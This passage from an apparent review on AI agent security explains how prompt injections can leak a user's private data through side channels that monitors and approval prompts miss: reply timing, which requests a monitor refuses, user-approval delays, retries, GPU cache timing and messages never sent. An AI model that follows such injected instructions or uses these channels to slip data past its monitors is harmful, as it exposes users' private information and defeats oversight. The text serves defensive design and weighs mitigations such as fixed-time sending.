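The outsider gets one message with the same text in both cases. Dongol proves that, whatever message the injection tries to send, an observer who sees only the content and order of messages learns nothing extra, as long as the model eventually stops obeying injected instructions. Every reply that Alice approves eventually goes out, and nothing else does. But an outsider who can time the reply learns whether the private data matches it.

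This leak is usually tiny. If the private data is a random four-digit PIN and Alice's reply happens to be a four-digit number, the timing reveals only whether the PIN is that number, which is about 0.0015 bits of information on average. But if the private data is a "yes" or "no" and Alice replies "yes", the timing reveals it completely. Approving exact messages is therefore far safer than approving a tool. A system could prevent the remaining leak by releasing every approved message at a fixed time.

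### Refusals and permissions as signals

A refusal can reveal information too. Dongol describes a monitor that lets an agent fetch a newsletter but no other page. An injection makes the agent request the newsletter if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. The monitor correctly blocks the forbidden request, but an outsider who can see whether the newsletter request arrived learns whether the secret is 0. The outsider may learn much more if error messages or public logs show the refused request, so Dongol advises designers to keep refusals from revealing a call's arguments.

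Asking the user for approval adds a delay that an outsider may notice. Suppose a stranger emails an agent to request a file. If the file is public, the agent replies at once. If it is restricted, the agent has to ask the user, and participants in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 16 to 39 seconds to decide, depending on the prompt. Even if the user refuses to share the file, the stranger can infer from the delay that it is restricted, which is itself private information.

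Retries produce more side-channel signals, as in CaMeL's retry loop. Standing permissions avoid repeated prompts, but they can also leak information. In PolicySniff, Fu and colleagues inferred which permission rules a model held in its cache by timing their own computations on the same graphics processor. The attack did not require the victim's agent to make any visible tool call. They conclude that controlling which calls an agent may make and controlling everything an outsider can observe are separate problems.

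### Why a prompt cannot show a side channel

An approval prompt shows the user one action, but a side channel leaks private data through how the agent's actions vary with that data. For example, the message "See you on Saturday" to a travel agent looks harmless in a prompt. To judge what it leaks, the user would have to know that the AI agent sends nothing when her balance is low.

A strict tracker could help in this simple case. It knows which condition controls the message, so the prompt could add, "The agent sends this only if your balance is above $10,000." Most side channels are harder to explain:

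- **Number.** Twenty yes-or-no answers can reveal a 20-bit balance, but each prompt concerns only one answer, and each answer seems trivial.
- **Choice.** When an agent opens a link on a malicious website, the address is ordinary public text. The information lies in which other links the agent passed over and what the site's owner knows about them.
- **Timing.** The prompt appears before the message leaves, so it cannot show when the message will arrive. The user's own response time changes the answer.
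- **Silence.** A message that the agent never sends produces no prompt, although its absence may tell an outsider something.

Some leaks never trigger a request for user approval. The length of an encrypted answer can leak information without a tool call, so no check runs. In Fenton's example, the tracker wrongly labels the final message as public and sends it without user approval. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their chained agents inherit this gap from CaMeL's interpreter.

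Showing a longer history in the prompt may not stop users from approving harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues' participants still approved some harmful requests that depended on a chain of steps, even when the prompt linked the steps. Those chains involved files that the system had recorded, whereas a side channel can depend on information that no log contains, such as what a website's owner already knows.

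Approval is a poor defence against side channels. Ordinary software can cap the number of requests or send messages on a fixed schedule without relying on the user's judgement. A system can also ask one broader question before it starts, such as whether websites may learn what the user is researching, instead of prompting the user for every page.

A reasonable compromise, shown in the last row of the illustration, is for the system to ask the user about explicit flows, which she has some chance of judging, and refuse the remaining implicit ones. She would lose some conditional actions, such as booking a train only if she can afford it, unless the policy treats a condition in her own request as permission to reveal whether that condition is met.
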